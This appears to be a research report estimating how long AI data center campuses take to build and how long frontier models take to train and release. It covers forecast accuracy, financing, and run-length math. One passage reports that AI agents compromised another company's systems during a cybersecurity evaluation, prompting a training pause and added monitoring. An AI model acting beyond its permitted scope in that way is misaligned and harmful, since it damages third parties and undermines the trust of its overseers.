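All three firms sell data about construction. Sightline Climate offers its reports to investors, lenders and equipment makers, and SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) promotes satellite data to investors, suppliers and builders. SemiAnalysis advertises its own model throughout its reply. Each firm gains if customers distrust announced dates, and SemiAnalysis gains further if they distrust cheaper data. In July a fourth firm, Currence, published the same range based on the same 777 projects, according to Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026), so its estimate adds nothing new.

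SynMax's test of the September 2025 list suggests that Sightline and SemiAnalysis can both be roughly right. Sightline's range is the better starting point for judging a newly announced project, especially one from a developer without a track record. SemiAnalysis's approach is better for estimating how much capacity the whole industry will add.

### Checking the forecasts for the whole year

SynMax forecast 14–16 GW of new American capacity for 2026 and argued against a figure of 21 GW, which it attributed to SemiAnalysis and to its own data partner, IIR. About 2 GW of the 21 GW was planned for sites where land had not yet been cleared. Several more gigawatts would have had to start earlier than the median date SynMax predicted for them.

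The 10 GW that started by June 2026 offers a rough check. If SynMax counted from the date of its list, 8 September 2025, that capacity arrived over 9.7 months:

- 10 GW ÷ 9.7 months = about 1.03 GW a month, or 6.2 GW in the first half of 2026
- 14–16 GW for the year would then require 7.8–9.8 GW in the second half
- 21 GW would require 14.8 GW, about 2.4 times the first-half pace

Growth at the largest sites slowed instead. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Abilene, Prometheus and Microsoft's two Fairwater sites together added about 2.2 GW of IT power in the first half of 2026 and 1.1 GW from July to November. These sites are only part of the market, but 21 GW now looks out of reach, and the total may even fall below SynMax's range.

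SynMax doesn't say whether it is comparing IT power or facility power. At the usual ratio of 1.3, 21 GW of facility power is about 16 GW of IT power, so mixing the two measures could explain much of the gap between the forecasts. Epoch AI's late-November total of 20.4 GW of facility power doesn't support the higher forecast, because it covers 99 AI sites in several countries and includes capacity from earlier years.

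### How five forecasts turned out

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five American campuses would pass 1 GW of facility power. All five forecast dates were too early. The later dates below use Epoch AI's current estimates of IT power and its usual ratios.

| Site | Forecast | Later estimate | Months late | What was unfinished or different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 | Some generators in February |
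| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 | Cooling equipment in January |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | Not expected | – | Complete at about 0.76 GW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | July 2027 (projected) | 14 | Gas plants for the tents, leased buildings |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 | Chillers on Building 6 in March |

Cleanview's separate satellite analysis also dates New Carlisle's first gigawatt to March. The Fayetteville forecast was wrong about the size rather than the date. Epoch AI had called the site a borderline case and now expects it not to grow beyond the 636 MW of IT power it reached in June.

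Even a careful outside forecast for a well-funded project can be months too early. Construction was well advanced at all five sites when Epoch AI made these forecasts, yet Abilene took about 12 months from the forecast date instead of 8½, or 1.4 times as long. The ratio was about 1.9 for New Carlisle and 2.2 for Colossus 2, and it will be about 3.2 for Prometheus if the new projection holds. For a campus under construction, doubling the forecast remaining time is a reasonable first guess, although this is based on very few cases.

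The delay rate for these five sites depends on the definition of delay. Two of the five (40%) will not reach 1 GW before the end of 2026, a test similar to Sightline's. Three or four (60% or 80%) missed the forecast by more than three months, depending on which day in July Epoch AI meant for Abilene.

### Core Scientific's delay in Denton

The delay at Denton, Texas, was visible from above two months before the deadline. Core Scientific provides buildings with power and cooling for other companies' chips, and its customer there is CoreWeave. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the promises through the company's financial reports:

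| Reporting period | Promise | Explanation for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | Begin delivery to CoreWeave by mid-2025 | None |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 250 MW for CoreWeave by the end of 2025 | Permits; redesign for Nvidia's GB200 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Delivery by the end of 2025 | Weather and construction |

The promise changed from a date for the first delivery to a date for a total amount, so it is hard to say how many months the project had slipped. Core Scientific also decided to add 70 MW at Denton while dealing with the permits. A customer should therefore write down the exact amount and milestone behind each promised date, and ask for both again whenever the date changes.

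An image showed Building 6 at Abilene without chillers, and the building was running five and a half months later. At that pace, the Denton buildings that still had no chillers on 29 October 2025 could not have been ready by the end of December. SemiAnalysis drew the same conclusion and warned its clients before CoreWeave reported its results. It argues that permits, weather and late equipment are common enough for an experienced builder to allow for them in the schedule.

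### When the money runs short

SemiAnalysis wrote its reply in June 2026, before lenders became more cautious. Global debt issuance for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In October the Financial Times, citing the regulatory data firm RegLayer, reported that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed or withdrawn by developers or blocked by authorities that year.

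Both Parekh and 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, say that the 47 projects include delayed ones, some of which may still be finished, although Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, describes all 47 as having fallen through. The figure can't be converted into a delay rate because it comes without the total number of projects that RegLayer follows. Analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned American pipeline credible. SemiAnalysis took a broadly similar view of Texas, where it regarded about a quarter of the requested capacity as real.

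The financing trouble is most visible at neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in one week in October, and the yield on one of its bonds rose above 15%. A company that has to borrow at that rate will find it harder to pay for its next site. Investors worry that CoreWeave leases data centers for 15 years or more but rents out the capacity for shorter periods. Its chief executive called the market's reaction irrational, and the shares later recovered somewhat.

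Nscale, a British neocloud, had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August, 5% of the nearly 500,000 it planned. Anthropic can leave its $45 billion contract if Nscale fails to fund a project in West Virginia or delivers it late. Microsoft has reportedly withdrawn from Nscale's first British data center, in Loughton, where the grid may not supply power until the 2030s. Nscale says its relationship with Microsoft is unchanged, but the withdrawal could endanger its share offering, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts, so if a power connection is late, Nscale could lose a customer and then the money for its other sites.

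Two other companies still have to raise large sums. Parekh reports that Nebius has perhaps 20% of the $250 billion it needs for 5 GW. SB Energy needs $174 billion and has paused its share offering. It has never completed a data center, but it is developing OpenAI's Milam campus and the 10 GW campus that OpenAI has agreed to lease. The dates for both campuses depend on financing as well as construction.

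The Financial Times partly blames the AI labs for the problem, saying that in their hurry to get computing power, they relied on inexperienced suppliers without fully checking whether the projects were feasible or could be financed.

### A checklist for a promised date

SemiAnalysis considers a project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined source of power, and permits. The checks below go further. They are listed in order of importance, from those that show whether a date is possible at all to those that show how close the site is to operating.

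1. Land cleared. On open land, allow at least 15 months from clearing to first operation. In SynMax's test, 12 projects had announced dates earlier than its fastest estimate, and 11 of them missed those dates. The average shift was 282 days. For a converted building, look for the first work on power and cooling instead.

2. Equipment ordered. Ask for dated orders and proof of payment for transformers, switchgear, chillers and any generators. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main lines for three to four years. Buyers of on-site power systems typically pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place. A paid deposit also shows that the developer has some money.

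3. Connection agreement signed. Check how many megawatts the utility will supply on the promised date. Without an agreement, a connection can take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. A site with its own power plant needs a gas contract, an air permit and a delivery date for the generators, and the New Mexico campus still lacked two of these in November 2026.

4. Chillers installed. Compare their capacity with the promised IT power. If a building has none, allow about half a year. If it has half, as the Nebius building in New Jersey did in late 2025, count only half the promised capacity.

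5. Substation energised. A substation can look complete before it carries any power, so ask the utility for the date. This check has less weight than the chillers because temporary generators can stand in for a substation, as they did at Colossus 1. If there is no temporary supply, a missing connection stops everything, as it did for Meta's finished tents at Prometheus.

6. The builder's record. This comes last because a good record can't replace missing equipment, and a newcomer can sometimes be fast. Crusoe had never built a large data center before Abilene, yet Cleanview calls its first two buildings the fastest it has measured. The later ones fell behind schedule, and the site reportedly went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of power and cooling problems. To adjust a new promise, divide the time the builder's last project took by the time it promised. DataOne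 took 10 to 11 months in New Jersey instead of four, a factor of about 2.6.

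## The training run and the steps to release

Once a cluster works, pre-training a frontier model on it typically takes three to six months. In this phase, the model learns from a very large dataset. The model then needs another one to seven months of training and testing before the public can use it. Post-training covers everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a grading system rewards its successful attempts.

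### Calculating the length of a run

The length of a run depends on how many operations the training needs and how many the cluster performs each second:

- run length = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation)

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 200,000 chips. Each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the run achieves 35% of that:

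- 200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second
- 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (7 × 10¹⁹) = 7.1 million seconds, or about 83 days

A run of this size is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3. The rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second is roughly an H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, about half the 8-bit rate that defines an H100-equivalent. Calculating with the 8-bit rate would therefore give a run length about half as long, which is right only if the training uses 8-bit arithmetic.

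With the same operations and utilisation, the run length is inversely proportional to the number of chips:

| Chips | Run length |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 331 days |
| 100,000 | 165 days |
| 200,000 | 83 days |
| 400,000 | 41 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 days |

The bottom rows are optimistic because utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When its developers went from 16 to 60 servers, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, apparently per chip. The same percentage drop would lengthen the 83-day run to 107 days.

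Better software can recover some of the loss. Fixing a mismatch between number formats made Solar Open's training 13.7% faster, and removing unnecessary padding gave another 14.5%. Either improvement would save about ten days of an 83-day run. ByteDance achieved 55% utilisation on 12,288 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate the example run would take 52 days instead of 83, so a planner who doesn't know the utilisation can easily be wrong by a month.

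### How long recent runs took

AI companies rarely publish the length of their largest runs. The table combines disclosed figures with estimates.

| Model | Chips | Length of pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | about 25,000 A100s | 90–100 days | Leaked data |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,384 H100s | at least 54 days | Meta's failure record |
| Grok 3, 2024–25 | up to 100,000 H100s | 4–6 months | Start and end dates |
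| Apertus 70B, 2025 | up to 4,096 GH200s | about 3 months | Developers' account |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | more than 100,000 GPUs | about 6 months | Outside estimate |

The figures for GPT-4 come from SemiAnalysis, as reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Meta's 54-day figure covers only the period for which it counted failures, so the whole run probably took longer.

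Training on Colossus 1 began in July 2024, and xAI had finished pre-training Grok 3 by January 2025, about six months later. xAI had all 100,000 chips for only the last four of those months. Reaching Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in those four months would have required a utilisation of about 43%. That is possible but high for a new cluster, so the true number may be somewhat lower.

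Apertus, an open model from Swiss public institutions, has the best-documented training run. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report that it took more than 6 million GPU hours over roughly three months. The run's maximum of 4,096 GPUs, working without a break, would have finished in about 61 days, so an average of about 2,800 must have been working. The maximum number of GPUs in a run can therefore be a poor guide to how long it takes.

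OpenAI calls Astra its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company hasn't said how long the run took. *GPT 6*, a web page of outsiders' estimates, puts pre-training at about January to July 2026. A January start fits Epoch AI's dates for Abilene, but the campus had only about 100,000 GPUs until late May, so the run may have started on fewer chips and added more later.

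If Astra's pre-training averaged 100,000 B200s for six months at 35% utilisation, it used about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, three times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. This is rough, since the length and utilisation are guesses.

Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 models released since 2020 that were each among the five largest by training compute when they came out. If the trend continues, a model released in September 2026 would take almost seven months to train, which is close to the outside estimate for Astra.

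### Why a run can be too long

A company that starts a training run early has more time to train, but commits itself to older chips and methods than if it started later. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this trade-off to derive a limit on how long a run should last.

Assume that the company must finish by a fixed date and that technology improves at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run of length *L* has to start *L* years before the deadline, when the technology is worse by a factor of exp(−*gL*). The value of the run is therefore proportional to:

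- *V* = *L* × exp(−*gL*)

To find the best length, set the derivative to zero:

- d*V*/d*L* = exp(−*gL*) × (1 − *gL*) = 0, so *L* = 1/*g*

Epoch AI's current estimates are that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year, while computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 a year. The two rates add up once they are converted to logarithms:

- *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year
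- *L* = 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The limit has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months because the rates are uncertain. The rate of algorithmic progress affects the limit most. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year, and a rate of 4 times a year would lower the limit to 7.1 months.

The peak is quite flat, as the same formula shows for other lengths:

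| Run length | Value compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A company that stops training after six months instead of 8.6 loses only 6% of the value. Finishing earlier is worth that loss if a competitor is about to release a better model, so actual runs should tend to be shorter than the limit.

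The result also depends on what the company can change during the run. Growing budgets are another reason to wait, but not for a company that can add new chips mid-run. Epoch AI thinks such additions are possible and leaves budget growth out of its 8.6-month figure. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the company adds chips but keeps the algorithms it started with. The limit in that case was 10.2 months with their original rates of progress. Putting the newer rates into that case gives about 6.6 months, if budgets keep growing as fast as Sevilla and colleagues assumed in 2022.

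The argument doesn't apply to a company that rents a small part of a large cloud. Such a company should wait as long as possible and then rent many chips for a short time. Frontier runs are too large for this approach.

There is little evidence that developers choose the length of a run this way. None of the 95 past runs in a 2023 test of the argument lasted longer than about six months, which is consistent with most versions of the limit. But the developers used chips that were on average two and a half years old, so they can't have been waiting for the best hardware. New chips also arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a month usually brings no improvement. Several researchers said they couldn't plan around progress because it was too hard to predict.

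Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they still see during training against the disadvantages of releasing later. It still expects an upper limit of about a year to hold. That seems reasonable, but an upper limit is not an estimate of how long the next run will take.

Epoch AI's numbers suggest that training runs will reach 8.6 months around May 2027 if the current trend continues, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, companies will need more chips to keep up that growth, so construction schedules will matter even more.

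### Interruptions and restarts

Because the chips work in step, one failure can stop the whole job, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. After a failure, it isolates the faulty machine and resumes from the last checkpoint, as *MoFa* (2025) describes. The company loses the work done since that checkpoint and the time needed to restart.

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. More than 90% of the time still went into useful training, so Meta lost less than 19 minutes per interruption on average.

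If chips fail as often as Meta's did, a run on 200,000 chips would be interrupted every 15 minutes. If each interruption still took 19 minutes, the run would make no progress. Companies that train at this scale must therefore restart much faster, prevent more failures, or let the job continue without the faulty parts.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance's ByteRobust system kept 97% of training time productive over three months on 9,600 GPUs, a loss of only about three days. It also mentions 38,236 explicit failures in that period. If all of them had occurred in this run, there would have been one every three and a half minutes, with about six seconds lost each time, so the count probably includes other jobs on ByteDance's clusters.

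Some faults corrupt a job's results without stopping it. ByteRobust checks for sudden jumps in the model's error or in the size of its updates, but these appear only after the damage has begun. Engineers then have to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault, and may lose more work than after a crash.

A security incident, not a hardware failure, caused the longest known interruption to Astra's training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause was about five times as long as the time ByteDance lost to failures in three months.

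OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after introducing stricter security requirements. The dates *GPT 6* gives for the two-week pause, 14–28 August, look wrong because OpenAI already described the pause in the past tense on 18 August.

The new safeguards may make later runs slower too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it uses to run the monitored models. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, so a reinforcement learning run could take up to 20% longer with the same number of chips.

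### Experiments before the run

Before committing months of a cluster's time, developers test their data, model design and settings in smaller runs. *SAKURAONE* (2026) analysed the jobs on a cluster used for a single language model project and found that small jobs were the most numerous but large ones took most of the GPU time. The small jobs also made poor use of their chips most of the time.

These experiments can take longer than the run itself. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that perhaps two years of research had gone into a forthcoming model with the internal name Spud. OpenAI could do that research on older clusters while Crusoe was building Abilene, so the research didn't necessarily delay the model. A company without an earlier cluster would have to rent chips for its experiments or wait until its own halls were ready.

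Apertus is a better guide to what a new team faces. Its developers began the campaign in early 2025 and released the model about eight months later, in September. The largest run took three of those months. Converting the text into tokens (the units a model reads) took only about 60 server-hours, but it slowed the shared storage for other users. One mathematical function in the model's design was incompatible with some software versions and kept jobs from running until engineers wrote a replacement. Storage problems that seemed solved came back when the team moved to a smaller model, which read data faster.

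Coles and colleagues write that the center temporarily gave the team more machines so that it could meet its release deadline. This was possible because the supercomputer also served other scientists. A company whose only cluster is already fully in use has no extra machines to add.

xAI did some of this work late. Its team spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training and running models, Musk said in December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news report. By the time the new software was ready, the first part of Colossus 2 had been running for about a year.

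### Reinforcement learning makes the end harder to date

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training, so a run was nearly finished when pre-training ended. That changed with reasoning models, which developers improve with much more reinforcement learning during post-training.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the change with rough costs. A developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. On a given cluster, a tenfold cut in pre-training compute would shorten an 83-day run to about eight days.

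Companies put much of the saving into more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the computing used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of the computing used for pre-training to the same amount in eight months. It couldn't keep growing that fast for much longer unless total computing needs grew as quickly. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had about as much pre-training as Grok 3, according to xAI's launch presentation. The additional computing went mainly into reinforcement learning.

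An operation count can understate how long reinforcement learning takes. By one rough estimate, reinforcement learning achieves only a quarter to a third of the utilisation of pre-training, partly because the chips spend time generating attempts and waiting for the slowest ones to finish. If both phases lasted three months on the same cluster, reinforcement learning would take half the time but account for only 20–25% of the operations.

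Training also has no natural end. The developer can stop, release the model, and continue training for the next version. OpenAI restarted training for a future version of Astra on 28 August, six days before it released the first one, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that Grok 4.5 was already in private testing at the two companies in late June, while reinforcement learning was still improving it.

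A quoted training time can refer to pre-training alone or to all training up to the released version. A planner is safer asking when each ends.

### From pre-training to release

In the interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman described OpenAI's process as pre-training, then reinforcement learning, then a last stage that shapes the model's behaviour and makes it easier to use. Safety testing overlaps with these steps, because testers can begin with early versions. The wait from the end of pre-training to release has varied a lot:

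| Model | Pre-training finished | First release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | about 7 |
| Grok 3 | by January 2025 | February 2025 | 1–2 |
| Grok 4.5 | May 2026 | Late June 2026, private test | 1–2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about July 2026, outside estimate | 3 September 2026, limited access | 1–2 |

GPT-4's long wait for release was partly OpenAI's choice. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model first so that its systems for serving users would be ready when GPT-4 came out. Recent waits are much shorter, even though post-training now uses far more computing. Competition is probably one reason. Companies also start with the post-training methods and tests they developed for the previous model.

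A safety problem can change the schedule late in the process, as it did with Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI then had to strengthen its safeguards before continuing some of the work or releasing the model.

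A spokesperson told Fortune that the resulting delay was "a certain number of weeks" and included the pause after the Hugging Face incident. Deutscher (2026) puts it at several weeks in *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*. OpenAI hasn't published the original date, so the exact delay is unknown.

Access also comes in stages, so a model's release date depends on which users are meant. A limited set of organizations got Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for ChatGPT subscribers and developers over the following days. Less restricted access for cybersecurity work was to follow within weeks. OpenAI also staggered the release of GPT-5.6 in June, in that case for government vetting, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (2026).

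### Grok 5 and the limits of a fast cluster

xAI's recent models are unusually easy to follow because Musk often announces when training should finish. The predictions have not been very reliable. On 9 June 2026, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that the 1.5-trillion-parameter model behind Grok 4.5 had finished training and was due for public release in mid-June. In late June it was still in private testing.

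On 18 July, Musk said a 2-trillion-parameter model for Grok 4.6 would finish initial training the following week, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). In early December, several versions of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing.

Grok 5 has been delayed much longer. In late 2025, xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, and Musk said it would have 6 trillion parameters. In April 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't say which would become Grok 5. On 10 November 2026, he said he thought Grok 5 might need another two or three months. That would put the release in January or February 2027, nine to eleven months after the end of the quarter in which it was originally planned.

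By then, about 15 months will have passed since Colossus 2 began operating, almost twice as long as xAI took to build the first part of the site. The software rewrite may explain some of the delay, as may the decision, which Musk announced only in August, to add 25 years of SpaceX's engineering data. 凤凰网 also mentions an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing from about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed. But a shortage of working chips is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since xAI had enough to train seven models in April and the site has more than doubled in size since.

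### Why releases come faster than clusters

The leading companies now release a new version every two to three months. Some of the intervals below are upper limits, because for some models only the date by which they were available is known.

| Company | Releases | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 (25 June 2026) to GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 70 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra (by 17 November) | at most 75 days |
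| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (about June 2026) to Fable 5.2 (by 17 November), two steps | about 85 days or less |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 (late June 2026) to Grok 4.8 (by 7 December), both in testing, three version numbers | about 54 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March 2025) to Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 238 days |

The June date for Fable 5 comes from a poll listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The November limit for both companies comes from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which lists a test of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's interval covers an earlier year and only major versions, so it can't be fairly compared with theirs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, appears in OpenAI's comparison from early September 2026, which suggests that Google also releases updates between major versions.

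A company that releases a model every 70 days would release about seven in the 17 months that a new campus typically needs to start operating.

One reason is that several releases can share the same pre-training. Brockman described Spud as a new base that OpenAI would build on, and its first release as only an early version. A company with a good base needs to repeat only the later steps, and the result can still be much better than the previous model.

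Companies also use the same cluster repeatedly. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*, and then trained Astra there. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. At that rate, a run that took OpenAI more than three months in 2022 would take little more than a day. Most experiments and many releases need only part of such a site.

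The largest pre-training runs have to wait for new clusters. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work at the start of the year. Post-training offered a way to improve models with less computing in the meantime. OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that it did so because a larger run would have taken too long in a competitive market. If a new campus opens six months late, its owner will probably have to postpone its next record-sized run but can keep releasing models trained on its existing clusters.

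## Total time from decision to released model

A company that decides today to train a frontier model needs roughly 10 months if it can rent a running cluster, 22 months if it converts an existing building, and 40 months if it builds a gigawatt campus on empty land. These are middle estimates. A well-prepared company could take just over half as long, and an unlucky one could take much longer.

### How the steps combine

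The company can wait for chips, power and a building at the same time, so only the longest of those three waits matters. The other steps follow one after another:

- *T* = max(*C*, *P*, *B*) + *I* + *L* + *R*

| Symbol | Months needed for | Section that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Chips to arrive | Securing chips by order or by rental |
| *P* | Power to reach the site | Permits and connection to the grid; Generating power on site |
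| *B* | The first building to be ready for racks | Constructing the halls and installing the cluster |
| *I* | Installing and testing the cluster | Constructing the halls and installing the cluster |
| *L* | Pre-training | The training run and the steps to release |
| *R* | Post-training, safety testing and release | The training run and the steps to release |

The first three waits all start on the day of the decision, so *P* and *B* include finding a site and getting permits.

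The formula also shows how long a company can put off an order. If power takes 30 months and chips take 9, the company can schedule chip delivery 21 months after the earliest possible date without delaying the model, and it will probably get a newer generation of chips. In a shortage, it should still sign the contract early.

All three schedules below use the same training times. Pre-training takes 3, 5 or 7 months. Seven months is close to what Epoch AI's trend of 1.4-fold annual growth in training time implies for a model released in late 2026. Post-training and release take 1, 2 or 4 months. Four months is a guess between the one or two months that recent models took and the seven that GPT-4 took.

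### Renting a running cluster

| Months | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a cluster and signing a contract | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Moving in and testing | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pre-training | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Post-training and release | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **5** | **10** | **19** |

The low value for the contract comes from Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1. Clawdbytes' *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute yet* (2026), a summary of an Epoch AI newsletter, says the deal also covers part of Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year. The high value is a guess for a company that can't find an owner with a cluster to spare, which could easily happen. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion this year and still not buy enough computing to meet demand.

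The critical path is the contract negotiation followed by training. In the middle case, training takes 7 of the 10 months, so a company in a hurry can save more time by shortening the training run than by negotiating faster.

### Converting an existing building

| Months | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Power | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Building | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Longest of the three | 6 (chips) | 12 (power) | 24 (power) |
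| Installation | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Pre-training | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Post-training and release | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **12** | **22** | **39** |

The critical path starts with the chips in the low case, because the company rents turbines and finds a suitable factory quickly, and with power in the other two cases.

xAI did slightly better than the low case, probably because it ordered chips early and overlapped its steps. It arrived in Memphis in March 2024 and released Grok 3 in February 2025, 11 months later.

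Most conversions go more slowly, and one that replaces the building saves little construction time. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site records, describes a 28 MW project in Dalton, Georgia. In June 2024 Core Scientific agreed to rebuild a data center there for CoreWeave and promised it for the first half of 2025. In May 2025 the site was still a cleared pad. The company announced completion about 16 months after the agreement, and Epoch AI counts the building as working only from February 2026.

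Core Scientific's converted site in Denton was quicker to start. By Epoch AI's dates, it had about 8,000 H100-equivalents after five and a half months and took 14 months to reach 130,000.

### Building a gigawatt campus on empty land

| Months | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Power | 15 | 30 | 48 |
| First building | 16 | 24 | 43 |
| Longest of the three | 16 (building) | 30 (power) | 48 (power) |
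| Installation in the first building | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Pre-training | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Post-training and release | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total, training on the first building** | **23** | **40** | **63** |
| Further wait for 1 GW | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| **Total, training only at 1 GW** | **31** | **52** | **87** |

The low case is based on Abilene, where the first racks arrived 13 months after land clearing. Adding three months for preparation makes it 16 months. On-site power took about as long. According to Cleanview, Crusoe ordered its first ten gas turbines in December 2024 and finished a 360 MW plant in January 2026. A new customer may struggle to match this, because orders like Crusoe's have lengthened the wait for these turbines.

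The middle case assumes a 30-month wait for power, the midpoint of Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for a very large power plant. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for a building shell in most American markets. It also cites an average American wait for power of four years, which is the high value used here. Companies with gigawatt plans can usually get power sooner than average because they choose sites based on power supply.

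The high value for the building combines the 14 months Cloudburst needed for local approval in Texas with the slow construction of Microsoft's first building in Wisconsin. A project would have to be unlucky at nearly every step to take 63 months.

New Carlisle is a useful check on the middle case because there is some evidence of when Amazon began planning it. WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject*, a weak source, dates site selection to late 2022. If that date is right, the first seven buildings took about 30 months from site selection, compared with 33 in the middle schedule. They took 16 months from land clearing. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives seven months for the same buildings, counted from September 2024.

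### What an early start saves

A company that trains on its first finished building can release a model 8 to 24 months before one that waits for a full gigawatt. This comparison is slightly uneven, because a single building supports a smaller training run. Abilene's dates show how much time a company saves when the run is the same size.

Suppose OpenAI had used every chip at Abilene for a single run and added each pair of buildings as it opened. Between late September 2025 and 1 November 2026, the campus had one building for 89 days, two for 150, four for 110 and six for 52:

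- (1 × 89) + (2 × 150) + (4 × 110) + (6 × 52) = 1,141 building-days
- 1,141 ÷ 8 = 143 days of work for the full campus

If OpenAI had waited for all eight buildings, it would have needed until late March 2027 to do the same amount of training. Smaller runs save more time:

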